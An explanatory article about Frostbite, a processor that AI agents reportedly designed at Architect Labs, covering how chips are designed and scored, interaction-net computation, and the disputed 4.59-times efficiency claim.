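# Frostbite and AI-driven processor design

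## How a processor is designed and how a design is scored

Frostbite is a general-purpose processor that AI agents designed, from the instructions it runs to the physical layout of its circuits. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, running tools such as simulators and acting on the results. The startup Architect Labs announced the processor on 18 November 2026. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core, averaged over 25 test programs. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), the claim is in dispute because nobody has manufactured the chip and because the core it was compared with is a simple one that the company will not name. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, notes that the lead also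 shrinks to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that the agents had not tuned the design on.

These objections turn on how engineers design a processor, and on what they can know about it before a factory has made one.

### From a program to a chip

Adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers illustrates the whole process. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and each has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an AI agent built such an adder at Verkor, a chip-design startup, and several of the stages below use figures from that paper.

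Designers start from the workloads, the programs the chip should run well. They look at how often those programs add, how many additions could run at once and how much precision the answers need. This usually takes weeks or a few months and produces a set of test programs, with targets for speed, power and cost.

The next step is the instruction set (ISA), the set of commands a processor can execute and that compilers translate software into. For the adder, the ISA specifies that an instruction such as "add register 2 to register 3" exists, which bits represent it and how the result is rounded. This step produces a manual. Most teams avoid the work by adopting x86, Arm or the open RISC-V instruction set. A new instruction set may take months to write down, but the software for it takes years. The choice of instruction set is also separate from the design of the core. Shilov (2026), in *Nuvacore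 reveals unconventional Core First CPU IP design strategy*, describes a startup that plans to design its core first and put off choosing an instruction set for as long as possible.

The microarchitecture is the arrangement of units, memories and connections that carries out the instruction set. Designers decide how many adders the chip has, where the operands are stored and how many steps an addition takes. A floating-point adder has to align the two exponents, add the fractions, shift the sum back into standard form and round it. Designers split this work into a pipeline, a series of short stages separated by registers, so that a new addition can start every clock cycle while earlier ones are still in progress. Verkor's brief did not specify the number of stages, and the agent chose 11. Designing the microarchitecture produces a written specification and a software model for trying out ideas,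 and it takes months for a large core.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. This also takes months for a large core. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) estimates that the entire design of even a basic RISC-V processor takes humans about 5,000 hours, roughly two and a half years for one person.

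Verification, the search for errors in that code, runs alongside and usually outlasts the writing. Its products are test programs and a record of what passed. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion, so nobody simulates them all. For its adder, Krishna and colleagues report, the agent generated 918,000 test cases and spent most of its effort on this stage. Human teams have the same experience:

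- On a large processor, verification commonly lasts a year or more. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, an earlier report on the same system, cite estimates that it takes over half of total spending.
- Processor projects can employ five verification engineers for every designer, according to an industry survey that Janapa Reddi (2026), in *Architecture 2.0*, a textbook in preview, summarises.
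- ZipCPU (2021), a hardware designer's blog, tells of a chip task planned for two to four weeks that reached the factory door five months later. One of its headings reads "Gates are cheap, verification is not".

Synthesis software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, which it picks from a library of small circuits that the factory supports. Verkor's adder was for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic, so synthesis mapped it to small lookup tables instead. The adder used 437 lookup tables and 586 one-bit registers. A synthesis run takes hours or days, and engineers repeat it for weeks or months while they change the RTL to reach the clock rate they want.

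In floorplanning, engineers decide where the large blocks of the chip go. Placement software then positions the gates and routing software draws the wires. Position matters even for an adder, because signals take time to cross a chip and a badly placed memory can add more delay than the addition itself. Janapa Reddi writes that people iterated for months on blocks of Google's AI chips, waiting up to 72 hours for the tools to evaluate each proposed layout.

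The design process ends in a GDS file, the final layout, which gives the shapes for each layer of the chip. After some weeks of final checks, the team sends the file to the factory, a step called tape-out. Chips come back months later. Engineers then spend further months running programs on them, measuring speed and power and looking for faults, before they either approve the chip for sale or list the repairs it needs. Repairs at this point are slow. *Why hardware development is hard*, an essay on processor engineering, puts the delay from a minor bug in a finished modern microprocessor at three months and the delay from a fundamental flaw in the architecture at five years. A 2024 survey in Janapa Reddi's book found that only 14% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success.

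The stages overlap, and a problem in the layout often sends engineers back to the RTL. Krishna and colleagues estimate that designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months and hundreds of engineers. The time and staff needed depend more on how much of the design is new than on its size. *EE Slashes CPU Design Cost* (Merritt, 2016) reported that one engineer with a few contractors had taped out a chip of 4.5 billion transistors in under a year. That chip repeated a single core 1,024 times and drew heavily on earlier designs.

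### Power, performance and area

Engineers score a circuit on power, performance and area (PPA). Area matters because it limits how many chips fit on a wafer, and so affects what each chip costs.

An adder shows why the three conflict. The simplest circuit for adding whole numbers passes the carry from one digit to the next, as people do on paper. It needs few gates, but the last digit has to wait for all the others. Working out the carries in parallel is faster but takes more gates, which draw more power. A deeper pipeline allows a faster clock but needs more registers. The best adder therefore depends on which quantity matters most. When Verkor's staff ordered an encryption circuit, they told the agent to maximise throughput and ignore power and area.

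Performance per watt combines two of the three measures into one number. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule. Because time cancels out, a slow chip can score very well if it uses little energy per operation.

The arithmetic is worth a look. Leaving aside current that leaks through idle circuits, the power of a chip is roughly

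P = a × C × V² × f

where a is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock rate. Performance rises with f as well, so f cancels. If engineers lower the voltage by a fifth, each operation takes 0.8² = 0.64 of the energy it took before. Performance per watt goes up by 56% with no change to the design, though the clock must then run slower. A ratio between two processors therefore means little without the voltages, the clock rates and the programs. Janapa Reddi builds this into the definition of efficiency: useful work divided by a named resource, for a stated design, workload and scenario.

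Arithmetic uses little of the energy in a general-purpose processor. Janapa Reddi reproduces rough estimates by the engineer Mark Horowitz for an old 45-nanometre process. If adding two 32-bit whole numbers takes 1 unit of energy, a floating-point addition takes 9. Fetching 64 bits takes 100 units from an 8-kilobyte memory on the chip, 1,000 from a 1-megabyte memory, and about 13,000 from a separate memory chip. The ratios differ on newer processes, but moving data still takes far more energy than adding it, so an architect can save more energy by improving the memories than by improving the adder.

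### In-order and out-of-order cores

A processor also spends energy deciding which instruction to run next. An in-order core starts instructions in program order. Suppose a program loads a number from memory, adds 1 to it, and then multiplies two unrelated numbers. The addition can't start until the load has finished, and the multiplication has to wait behind the addition, even though it doesn't use the result of either.

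An out-of-order core starts the multiplication at once. To do that safely, it needs circuits that hold a window of pending instructions, track which ones need which results, keep temporary values separate, and put the results back into program order at the end. These circuits often make the core much faster, but they take up area and use power even when a program has no work that can be done in parallel.

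Architect Labs argues for Frostbite on the grounds that ordinary programming languages hide the dependencies between parts of a program, so the hardware has to use extra resources to detect them at run time. Frostbite takes programs in a form that keeps these dependencies explicit.

The distinction also matters for the headline figure. Architect Labs describes the rival core as superscalar, meaning it can start more than one instruction per cycle. TechSpot describes it as a simple in-order design, similar to the small cores that handle light background tasks in phones. A core can be both. Such a core is easy to beat on speed but may be harder to beat on performance per watt, since it has no reordering circuits to power.

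### What a result is worth before the chip exists

A pre-silicon result comes from simulation or models before the chip is made. How much to trust it depends on which simulation or model produced it.

- A simulator runs programs on a software model of the chip and counts clock cycles. Janapa Reddi gives minutes to days for a detailed run. The cycle count can be exact if the model matches the RTL, but clock rate and power have to come from somewhere else.
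- Synthesis gives a gate count, an area and a first estimate of the clock rate, before anyone knows how long the wires will be.
- The final layout supplies the wires, which makes area and timing much firmer. Power still depends on the activity that engineers feed into the power model. VerCore, a small RISC-V processor by Verkor's agent, had a target of 1.6 GHz and reached 1.48 GHz at this point, Krishna and colleagues report. Its layout used ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs.
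- An FPGA can run long programs on real hardware and expose errors that slow simulation would never reach. Its speed and power do not carry over to a manufactured chip. The encryption circuit in *Design Conductor 2.0* ran at 1 GHz in its FPGA version and 3.2 GHz in a 7-nanometre layout, and the agent gave the two versions different internal designs. An "FPGA result" may also be only the design tools' estimate, with no board involved.
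- Silicon settles speed, power and manufacturing faults by measurement. What remains open is whether the test programs resemble the work that buyers will give the chip.

A design can lose its lead as its evaluation becomes more realistic. Janapa Reddi describes a typical case in which a design stays ahead for weeks in a cycle-level simulator, then loses its lead at synthesis because the simulator did not account for the timing and wiring problems the design created. Frostbite has passed that stage, since Architect Labs carried it to a final layout, but its power figures still come from models, as TechSpot points out. Architect Labs plans to let the public run programs on an FPGA version, which would be good evidence that the design works but almost none about the 4.59 figure.

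### What "designed by AI" can mean

News reports use the phrase for very different amounts of work, so it helps to know what people had already decided when the AI started.

| What the AI did | What people had fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placed the blocks | The architecture and the circuits | Floorplans for blocks of Google's AI chips |
| Rewrote or extended RTL | A working design and detailed instructions | A network switch that gained the ability to sum numbers in passing data (Krishna and colleagues) |
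| Implemented a specification | The instruction set, the kind of pipeline and the targets | VerCore, from a 219-word brief (Krishna and colleagues) |
| Chose the architecture | The test programs and the goal | Frostbite (Architect Labs) |

The boundaries are not sharp. VerCore's brief required five stages and in-order execution, but the agent found its own way to resolve branches early and designed a fast multiplier without being asked. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* still described the result as fairly straightforward by industry standards, with no caches or out-of-order execution. The label also applies to systems other than language models. The system in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* learned a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and outputs in under five hours, but people had chosen the instruction set that those examples came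 from.

There are four competing views of this work. Architect Labs holds that agents with enough freedom can invent architectures that people would have struggled to reach. A more cautious view is that agents work best when building and improving what people specify. Verkor's staff described their own first system as "more like a highly skilled and inexhaustible implementer than a true designer". Sceptics reply that published gains in AI chip design often shrink when compared with a stronger baseline. The most far-reaching view is that AI will speed up its own supply of computing power by designing the chips it runs on. BriefGlance's *The Designless Revolution* quotes a company phrase for this, a "tightening flywheel".

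## How Frostbite computes

Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation in which a program and its data form a single graph. *Interaction Nets* (Lafont, 1990) introduced the model. A computer runs a net by replacing small pieces of the graph with other pieces, following fixed rules, until no rule applies. The remaining graph is the answer. The graph alone determines what can happen when, because a net has no list of instructions and no counter pointing to the next one.

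### Nodes, ports and rules

A net consists of nodes and the wires between them. Every node has a type, such as "zero" or "add", which determines how many ports it has. A port is a point where one wire can attach. Each node has exactly one principal port, and the rest are auxiliary ports. The definition in *An Encoding of Interaction Nets in OCaml* (2025) allows a node to have no auxiliary ports. Papers on the subject usually call nodes "agents", but these are unrelated to AI agents.

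When a wire connects the principal ports of two nodes, the nodes form an active pair, and the computer can rewrite them. A rewrite, or interaction, replaces both nodes with a small new net. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (2015) gives two conditions for the rewrite rules. The new net must keep all the old pair's outside connections, so the surrounding graph stays intact. Each pair of node types can have at most one rule, so the computer never has to choose between rules.

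The direction of a node's principal port depends on what the node represents. In *The Complexity of Interaction (Long Version)* (2015), nodes that represent data have their principal port on the output side, while nodes that represent functions have it on the side of their first argument, which they must examine before computing anything. An active pair therefore usually connects a function to a finished piece of data.

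A port takes only one wire and a wire has only two ends, so each value goes to exactly one place, a property computer scientists call linearity. A program therefore needs a node to copy any number it uses twice and a node to erase any number it ignores. XXIIVV's *interaction nets* describes a minimal system of three node types and four rules that can express any computation. When the eraser in that system meets another node, it removes the node and leaves a new eraser on each of the node's auxiliary wires, so the erasing spreads through the whole unwanted part of the graph. A net therefore needs no garbage collector, the background routine that many programming languages use to find memory that is no longer in use.

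### Adding 2 and 1

Xie (2023), in *Programming with Interaction Nets*, follows Lafont's examples and starts with the natural numbers. A node Z stands for zero, and a node S stands for "one more than", so 1 is S(Z) and 2 is S(S(Z)). Z has only a principal port. S also has one auxiliary port, which connects to the number it adds one to. The node Add's principal port connects to the first number, and its two auxiliary ports connect to the second number and the result.

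Addition takes two rules:

- When Add meets Z, both nodes disappear, and the second number's wire joins the result wire. In ordinary notation, 0 + y = y.
- When Add meets S, the S moves to the result side, and Add connects to whatever came after it. In ordinary notation, (1 + x) + y = 1 + (x + y).

The net for 2 + 1 starts with six nodes and can be written as Add(S(S(Z)), S(Z)). Its only active pair is Add and the outermost S of the first number. The other S nodes aren't in active pairs because their principal ports connect to auxiliary ports.

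1. Add meets the outer S. The S moves out to the result, giving S(Add(S(Z), S(Z))).
2. Add meets the remaining S of the first number, giving S(S(Add(Z, S(Z)))).
3. Add meets Z. Both disappear, and the untouched second number takes their place, giving S(S(S(Z))), which is 3.

Adding m and n takes m + 1 rewrites whatever the size of n, because no rule depends on the second number's value. A practical machine would instead store a whole 32-bit number in one node and use an ordinary adder. Unary numbers are useful here because every rewrite is visible.

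In this example only one pair is active at any time, so a second processing unit would be idle. A second unit could be used if another addition followed, as in (2 + 1) + 1, because the outer Add can start as soon as the inner one has released its first S.

| Step | Inner Add (2 + 1) | Outer Add (the result + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meets an S and releases it | Waits |
| 2 | Meets an S and releases it | Meets the first S |
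| 3 | Meets Z and disappears | Meets the second S |
| 4 | | Meets the third S |
| 5 | | Meets Z and disappears |

The seven rewrites take five steps because some of them overlap, though nothing in the program or the hardware schedules the overlap. *Conditional Nested Pattern Matching in Interaction Net* (2024) lists as one of the model's benefits that other computations can use the finished parts of a result without waiting for the rest. Some sums have two active pairs from the start. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) works through one such sum, 1 + (0 + 1), where both additions already have a finished first number.

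### Why the order of rewriting cannot change the result

If a net contains two active pairs, a computer can rewrite them in either order, or both at once, and arrive at the same net. Alexiev (1998) derives this property from the locality of the rules and the fact that two active pairs can't share a node, because the shared node would need two principal ports. Rewriting one pair removes only its own two nodes and the wire between them, so the other pair stays active and subject to the same single rule.

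The two pairs may still be neighbours. In step 2 of the table, a wire connects the inner Add to the S that the outer Add is about to consume. Each rewrite reattaches its own end of that wire, and the outcome is the same whichever comes first. *An Explicit Framework for Interaction Nets* (2010) gives a formal proof that covers such cases, for any set of rules with at most one rule per pair of node types.

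The result for two rewrites extends to a whole program, because swapping neighbouring rewrites can turn any order of work into any other. If a program finishes at all, it finishes in every order with the same answer and the same total number of rewrites. A poor schedule can therefore leave units idle, but it can't create extra work.

Ordinary parallel programs lack this guarantee. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each add 1 to a shared count of 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and the count is one short. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other. In a net, the count has a single owner and an Add node has to combine the two contributions, so the result is always 7.

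The guarantee limits what a pure net can express. A pure net can't, for instance, take whichever of two answers arrives first, since the result would then depend on timing. The hardware must also preserve the guarantee. If two units rewrite neighbouring pairs at the same moment, both change the ends of one wire, and the circuits must make sure that neither change overwrites the other. Software for ordinary processors prevents such overwrites with atomic operations, which are memory updates that no other core can interrupt.

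### How much parallel work a program contains

Architect Labs illustrates the model with a small search problem: placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. A conventional C++ program tries one position at a time and backtracks when a position fails. In the net, the branches of the search share no data that could change, so many branches have work ready at once. The search takes 3,183 interactions, and its critical path, the longest chain in which each interaction needs the previous one's result, is 262 steps. On average, 3,183 / 262 ≈ 12 interactions are ready at each step.

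These two numbers limit how fast any machine can run the net. Suppose it has P units, each of which can do one interaction per step. Together they do at most P interactions in a step, so the work takes at least 3,183 / P steps. No number of units can shorten the critical path. So

number of steps ≥ max(262, 3,183 / P)

If no unit stays idle while work is ready, the total is at most 262 + (3,183 − 262) / P steps. In any step when a unit is idle, the others are running every ready interaction, so the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter. This can happen at most 262 times. In every other step, the machine completes P interactions.

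| Units | Fewest steps | Most steps | Speed-up over one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,183 | 3,183 | 1 |
| 4 | 796 | 992 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 16 | 262 | 444 | 7.2 to 12.1 |

With four units, the amount of work limits the speed, and nearly all of the hardware can stay busy. Adding units beyond 13 can't lower the minimum running time, because the critical path becomes the limit. With 16 units, even a perfect schedule leaves about a quarter of the capacity unused. Real machines will do worse than these figures, which assume that every interaction takes equally long and that moving work between units takes no time.

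The example is weaker as a comparison with C++. An interaction and a C++ instruction involve different amounts of work, so twelve interactions at once does not mean twelve times the speed of the C++ program. A programmer could also divide the same search among several cores by hand. The net makes this unnecessary because, as Architect Labs stresses, the parallelism was there without any rewriting of the program.

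Five queens is also a favourable case. According to *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets*, some nets have hundreds of thousands of active pairs at once, while others are inherently sequential.

### Running nets on ordinary chips

Interaction nets don't require special hardware. HVM2 is a program that runs them on ordinary processors and graphics chips, and *hvm 2.0.22*, its published source package, reports the following speeds for programs that are not sequential:

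- 400 million interactions per second on one thread of an Apple M3 Max
- 5,200 million on 16 threads of the same chip, which is 13 times as many
- 74,000 million on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card with 32,768 threads, which is 185 times as many as on the single Apple thread

The 13-fold gain from 16 threads shows that the parallelism is real and that software can use most of it. The single-thread speed suggests that special hardware could help. An M3 Max core runs at about 4 GHz, so each interaction takes roughly ten clock cycles. The core has to load both nodes, look up the rule for their types, write the new nodes, reconnect the wires and note any new active pairs. Each of these steps takes at least one ordinary instruction. A processor with its own instructions for nets can combine some of these steps and arrange its memory to suit them.

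### Tiles, quads and shared memory

According to PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor i twierdzi, że jest on prawie 5* (2026), Frostbite consists of many small processing tiles in a mesh instead of one large core. Each tile has its own local memory, which can hold the part of the graph that the tile is working on.

The form of a net makes this storage fairly simple. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* points out that, because every node has just one principal port, a computer can store a net as a collection of trees whose links run in only one direction. An active pair is then a place where the roots of two trees meet. A list of these pairs serves as a to-do list, and a unit can start work on any entry.

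A quad consists of four tiles and four L3 nodes. L3 usually means the third level of memory on a chip, which is larger and slower than the levels closest to the processing units. The tiles of a quad share it. The L3 nodes are blocks of memory, unrelated to the nodes of a net. The headline efficiency figure is for a quad, but a larger layout has 16 tiles.

The tiles divide the work among themselves without a central scheduler. According to PC Format, each tile first works through its own active pairs and can take work from neighbouring tiles when it runs out. Programmers know this technique from software as work stealing. If the neighbours have no work to spare, the tile can switch to an inactive state to save energy. TechSpot notes that nobody had asked the AI agents for work stealing.

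On a quad, the five-queens search might run as follows. One tile starts with the whole problem while the other three are idle. Its first few rewrites produce separate branches for the possible positions of the first queen. The two adjacent tiles each take a branch, and the fourth tile soon takes work from one of them. Towards the end, most branches have finished and the only work left is combining their results. This is mostly sequential, so the tiles power down one by one.

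Sharing work adds little overhead when the chip is busy, because idle tiles look for work and a busy tile never has to search for a helper. Powering down idle tiles improves performance per watt. Stopping a tile's clock eliminates the energy it spends on switching, and cutting its supply voltage also stops leakage current. Without powering down, a program with little parallelism would waste power on three idle tiles in every quad.

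Order-independence lets the tiles exchange work at unpredictable moments without changing the program's answer. The design also has no central scheduler that every tile must consult, which should make it easier to add tiles. Tendrils Compute, which makes the programming language for Frostbite, is designing its own interaction-net computer that scales to thousands of cores, according to F4 Fund, an investor in the company. Frostbite's 16-tile layout is only a modest test of whether such designs scale.

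### Which conventional parts the design leaves out

The wires of a net already show the dependencies that an out-of-order core has to detect while a program runs. If two nodes form an active pair, everything the rewrite needs is present, and no other rewrite can interfere. Frostbite therefore doesn't need reordering circuits.

The design also drops the hardware for cache coherence. In a conventional multicore chip, each core keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache, a small and fast memory. If two cores hold a copy of the same number and one of them changes it, the hardware has to send a message that cancels or updates the other copy before a core reads the old value. The cores exchange such messages constantly, and Architect Labs argues that the coherence protocols take up chip area and power and scale poorly. In a net, every value has one owner, so no second copy can go out of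 date.

A single owner also lets the chip keep a value in a small memory next to the tile that will use it. This could save a lot of energy, since fetching from a small memory takes far less energy than fetching from a large one. Frostbite still has several levels of memory, though, and a program whose graph doesn't fit on the tiles has to use the slower ones.

These arguments apply most directly to a comparison with a large multicore processor. They explain less of Frostbite's lead over the processor Architect Labs chose for comparison, a single in-order core, because that core has no reordering logic to remove and no other cores to stay consistent with. Frostbite's advantage over it must come mainly from more efficient memory access, sharing work among the tiles and powering down idle tiles.

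Frostbite also needs circuits that a conventional core lacks. They have to recognise the new active pairs that each rewrite creates, find space for new nodes, free the space used by old ones, and carry wires between tiles.

### Copying and looking up data

Linearity removes the trouble with shared data by ruling out sharing, so a program must copy whatever it uses more than once. *Conditional Nested Pattern Matching in Interaction Net* gives rules for multiplying unary numbers, in which (1 + x) × A becomes A + (x × A). Since A now appears twice, the net has to duplicate it. Multiplying 3 by 4 with these rules takes 39 rewrites:

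| Purpose | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Working through the 3 | 4 |
| Adding | 15 |
| Copying the 4 three times | 15 |
| Erasing the last copy | 5 |

About half of the work is copying and erasing. Storing each whole number in a single node would greatly reduce that work, but a list or a tree would still have to be copied node by node.

Matrix multiplication, one of the programs on which the agents tuned Frostbite, shows how much copying ordinary data can require. Multiplying two 32-by-32 matrices takes 32,768 multiplications of single numbers, and each entry is used in 32 of them. If every use requires its own copy, the program makes 63,488 copies, almost two per multiplication. A conventional core also moves a lot of data, because for most multiplications it has to load both numbers from its cache into registers. Copying adds little overhead within a tile's own memory, but much more when the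 copies have to travel across the chip.

The model does avoid duplicating work. *An Implementation of Nested Pattern Matching in Interaction Nets* (2010) explains that a net can never duplicate an active pair. If two parts of a program need the result of a long calculation, the net does the calculation once and then copies the answer.

A node can also examine only one neighbour at a time, which adds steps to some simple tasks. The same paper gives the example of finding the last element of a list. The function node can examine the first element, but it has to turn into a helper node to examine the rest of the list and check whether another element follows. A conventional program can do both checks in the same piece of code.

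Mutable arrays fit the model poorly. An array is a block of memory in which a program can read or change any element directly, and a conventional processor reaches element 500 with a single address calculation. If a net stores the elements as a list, reaching element 500 means passing through 499 others first. A balanced tree of 1,024 elements reduces this to ten levels, but changing an element means rebuilding the ten nodes above it.

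Linearity gets around this by letting only one part of the program own an array, so that part can safely overwrite it in place. All reads and writes then have to go through the owner, one after another, unless the program first splits the array into pieces. This suits work that divides into neat blocks better than sorting or graph search, where the next position to visit depends on the data. Architect Labs tested Frostbite on both kinds of program, but it ran three of the array-based ones at a 64th of the usual benchmark size, where much more of the data fits in small memories.

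### Traffic and sequential work

Sharing work between tiles creates traffic. When a tile takes an active pair from its neighbour, the wires on the pair's auxiliary ports still lead back to nodes in the neighbour's memory. If the two additions in (2 + 1) + 1 ran on different tiles, every S that the inner Add released would have to cross between them, and each crossing could easily take longer than the rewrite it made possible. A whole branch of the five-queens search is much better to move because it involves many interactions and returns a small result. Hardware that shares work automatically has to move large pieces more often than small ones, or the extra traffic will cancel the gain.

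Taking work only from neighbours keeps the distances short but slows the spread of work across a larger chip. In a four-by-four grid where each tile takes work only from those directly beside it, work that starts in one corner needs six moves to reach the opposite corner, compared with two in a quad.

Long sequential chains gain nothing from additional tiles. In a digital filter where each output depends on the outputs before it, or in a SHA-256 hash, where each round needs the result of the last, the critical path makes up most of the work. In the equivalent of the bound max(262, 3,183 / P) for such a program, the first number is almost as large as the numerator of the second, so raising P hardly changes the bound. Four of Architect Labs' 25 programs are of this kind. How well a quad does on them depends almost entirely on the performance of a single tile and on how little power the other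 three use while they wait.

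## How AI agents designed Frostbite, and how much of it was new

Architect Labs wanted to find out whether its AI systems could come up with a processor that radically outperforms human designs. In an earlier project, Redwood, its agents had implemented an architecture they were given. For Frostbite, the company did not specify an architecture, and it says the design began with "zero architectural priors".

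### The case for discovery

The company's main argument is that agents can design hardware and software together. People rarely manage this on a large processor because one team handles the compiler, another the instruction set and several more the circuits, and each treats the others' work as more or less fixed. An engineer who thinks of a useful new instruction has to persuade the compiler team to support it before anyone can measure what it saves. An agent can add the instruction, change the compiler and run the test programs itself. Architect Labs says its agents revised every layer from the compiler to the final layout, and argues that this makes designs possible that weren't before.

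Agents could also make it cheaper to try an unfashionable idea. Most employers would refuse to let human architects spend years on a chip that gives up the usual instruction sets, the program counter and coherent caches all at once, and runs no existing software. If agents can build a working version for the price of some computing time, an idea only has to look promising to be worth trying.

Architect Labs says its staff were surprised by what they found when they examined the design closely, including hardware and runtime features that would otherwise have been difficult to devise. The clearest example is that idle tiles take work from busy neighbours, a feature nobody had requested. The design also kept a large lead on the programs the agents had not tuned it on. A processor that only exploited quirks of its tuning programs would probably have lost that lead.

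### From test programs to a finished layout

People first decided what the processor should be good at. They grouped programs by how each one exposes its work to the hardware, and from each group they chose some for the agents to tune on and others to hold back.

| How the work appears | Programs for tuning | Programs held back |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent pieces | Matrix multiplication, ChaCha20 encryption, sparse matrix times vector | 2D convolution, radix sort, principal component analysis |
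| Rounds of parallel work | Fast Fourier transform, binomial | Longest common subsequence, breadth-first search, k-means clustering, LU solve, finite element analysis |
| Long sequential chains | Biquad filter, SHA-256 | Huffman coding, Kalman filter |
| Branches that depend on the data | JSON | Random forest, LZ4 decompression |
| Recursion | Merge sort, n-queens | Quicksort, k-d tree, Fibonacci |

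The company added five of the held-back programs later because it wanted more practical ones: the Kalman filter, principal component analysis, finite element analysis, the LU solve and LZ4.

The agents then read research papers and existing benchmarks, and built models in Python to compare high-level ideas. Such a model can be very short. It might run a program and count one clock cycle for each rewrite and five for each trip between tiles. Changing the design means changing a few numbers, so an agent can compare many ideas quickly.

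The weakness of this method is that the result depends on the assumed number of cycles per operation. The five-queens search has 3,183 interactions, so four tiles need at least 796 cycles if each interaction takes one cycle. If the real circuit needs three cycles per interaction, because its memory can't read both nodes and update their neighbours at once, the minimum rises to 2,388. The agent could not have detected this difference from the Python model.

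Based on this comparison, the agents chose interaction nets and produced a 141-page PDF covering the requirements, the findings so far, the programming model, the runtime (the system that manages a program while it runs) and the main blocks of the chip. Architect Labs describes the document as a starting point, far from the final architecture.

The document lasted until the agents had generated the first RTL. Many of its estimates then turned out to be far from correct, according to Architect Labs. TechSpot calls many of the numbers physically impossible and says the team deleted the document.

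Deleting outdated text was probably more important than it would have been in a human team. An engineer who knows that a chapter is out of date will ignore it, but an agent starting a fresh session has only the information in the project's files, and may base new work on an estimate that somebody disproved a week earlier. Ambiguous prose can mislead agents too. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team built its own specification language, ASL, to keep the agents from drifting into ambiguous prose, and used it to write Arcmodel, a model of the whole system.

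After the first RTL, groups of agents looked for improvements in parallel, testing each proposed change on a fast software model of the whole chip. The agents worked in separate "worktrees", copies of the project's files that one agent can change without disturbing the others, so bad ideas are easy to abandon. Merging good changes is harder, because two changes that each help alone may need the same limited memory or solve the same problem.

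Faisal reports that the company considered 58 design ideas and kept 37, or 64%. This high rate for speculative ideas suggests that most were sensible improvements to a settled concept, or that the agents had dropped the weaker ones before anyone counted them. The search covered only a small part of the possible designs. If each of the 58 ideas can be in or out, there are 2^58 combinations, almost 300 million billion. Agents that test changes one by one and keep the ones that help try very few of these combinations, and an idea they rejected early might have worked well with one they adopted later.

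The agents then produced a GDS file of the design for a 7-nanometre process. According to Faisal, the design reached 800 MHz at synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout. A program that needs a fixed number of cycles therefore takes 1.6 times as long at the final speed as at the synthesis speed. A cycle-counting model can't detect this loss, so some of the 37 ideas may have looked better during the search than in the finished layout.

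### What the ablations could explain

The company's timeline of the project ends with ablations, tests in which engineers remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the design becomes. Neither TechSpot nor Faisal gives the results, which would help show whether the total gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones. If the gains from 37 changes multiplied together to make a design 4.59 times as efficient, each change would have to contribute only 4.2% on average, but a single strong concept with 36 minor refinements could give the same total.

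Removing features one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. Work sharing and powering down both reduce the waste from idle tiles, so if the engineers remove only one, the other makes up for part of the loss. The engineers would also need to remove both together.

The two news reports also leave out how long the agents ran, how much the computing cost and which language models the agents used. TechSpot reports that Verkor's agent designed its RISC-V processor in 12 hours. Time and cost matter for Faisal's suggestion that agents could move the bottleneck in chip design from engineering hours to computing and verification. If the search took months of staff time to supervise, or cost as much as a human team, the agents have not moved that bottleneck far.

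### How empty the starting point was

In one sense, "zero architectural priors" is a fair description. TechSpot confirms that the agents had no starting design. Nobody gave them a RISC-V core to improve, and they could change the instruction set. But the agents had plenty of prior knowledge, and people had already narrowed the problem.

The company sorted its test programs by how they expose parallel work, which made parallelism the main subject of the search. Seven of the ten tuning programs are in the parallel, staged or recursive groups, which can gain the most from a machine that finds independent work by itself. If the company had started from operating systems, databases and web browsers, the agents might have picked another concept.

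*What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of Janapa Reddi's MLSysBook textbook, offers a useful way to divide the credit. In it, the human architect decides which parts of a design are fixed, which parts the automated tool may change, and when there is enough evidence to commit. In the chapter's example, the brief fixes a RISC-V basis and a 3-watt limit. Architect Labs fixed much less of the machine, but it still set the goal and the tests, and the team threw out the first specification.

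The agents also had a programming language to work with, Tendrils Compute's Vine, which lets programmers write loops, if-statements and functions much as they would in Rust. Vine existed well before Frostbite. InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* described it in March 2025.

Vine's compiler already did the substantial job of turning such code into a net. According to InfoQ, the compiler parses the files, works out what each name refers to and checks the types. It then simplifies complex expressions, converts the control flow into a graph and analyses how data moves through it. The last stage writes a net in Ivy, a low-level language that runs on ordinary computers through a program called the IVM. Architect Labs says its agents revised the compiler too. Presumably they concentrated on translating nets into Frostbite's own instructions, a step Vine didn't need.

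| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The goal and the 25 test programs | People at Architect Labs |
| The specification language ASL | People at Architect Labs |
| Interaction nets | Lafont, in 1990 |
| Vine and its route from source code to nets | Vine's developers |
| The comparison of concepts and the choice of nets | Agents, using published research |
| The instruction set, microarchitecture, RTL and layout | Agents |
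| Changes to the compiler | Agents |
| The 7-nanometre process | The chip industry |

The idea of building hardware for interaction nets was also public. In *Towards an Optimal Computer*, which readers were discussing by July 2024, Taelin argued that processors inspired by interaction nets would have tangible benefits. Taelin's company develops HVM2, the software that runs nets on ordinary chips. Taelin reasoned that functional languages rely on substitution, which replaces a variable with its value. One substitution may copy a value of any size any number of times, so no circuit can be guaranteed to finish it in a fixed time. The rules of interaction combinators, a minimal kind of interaction net, break this work into small, constant-time steps that engineers can build in hardware.

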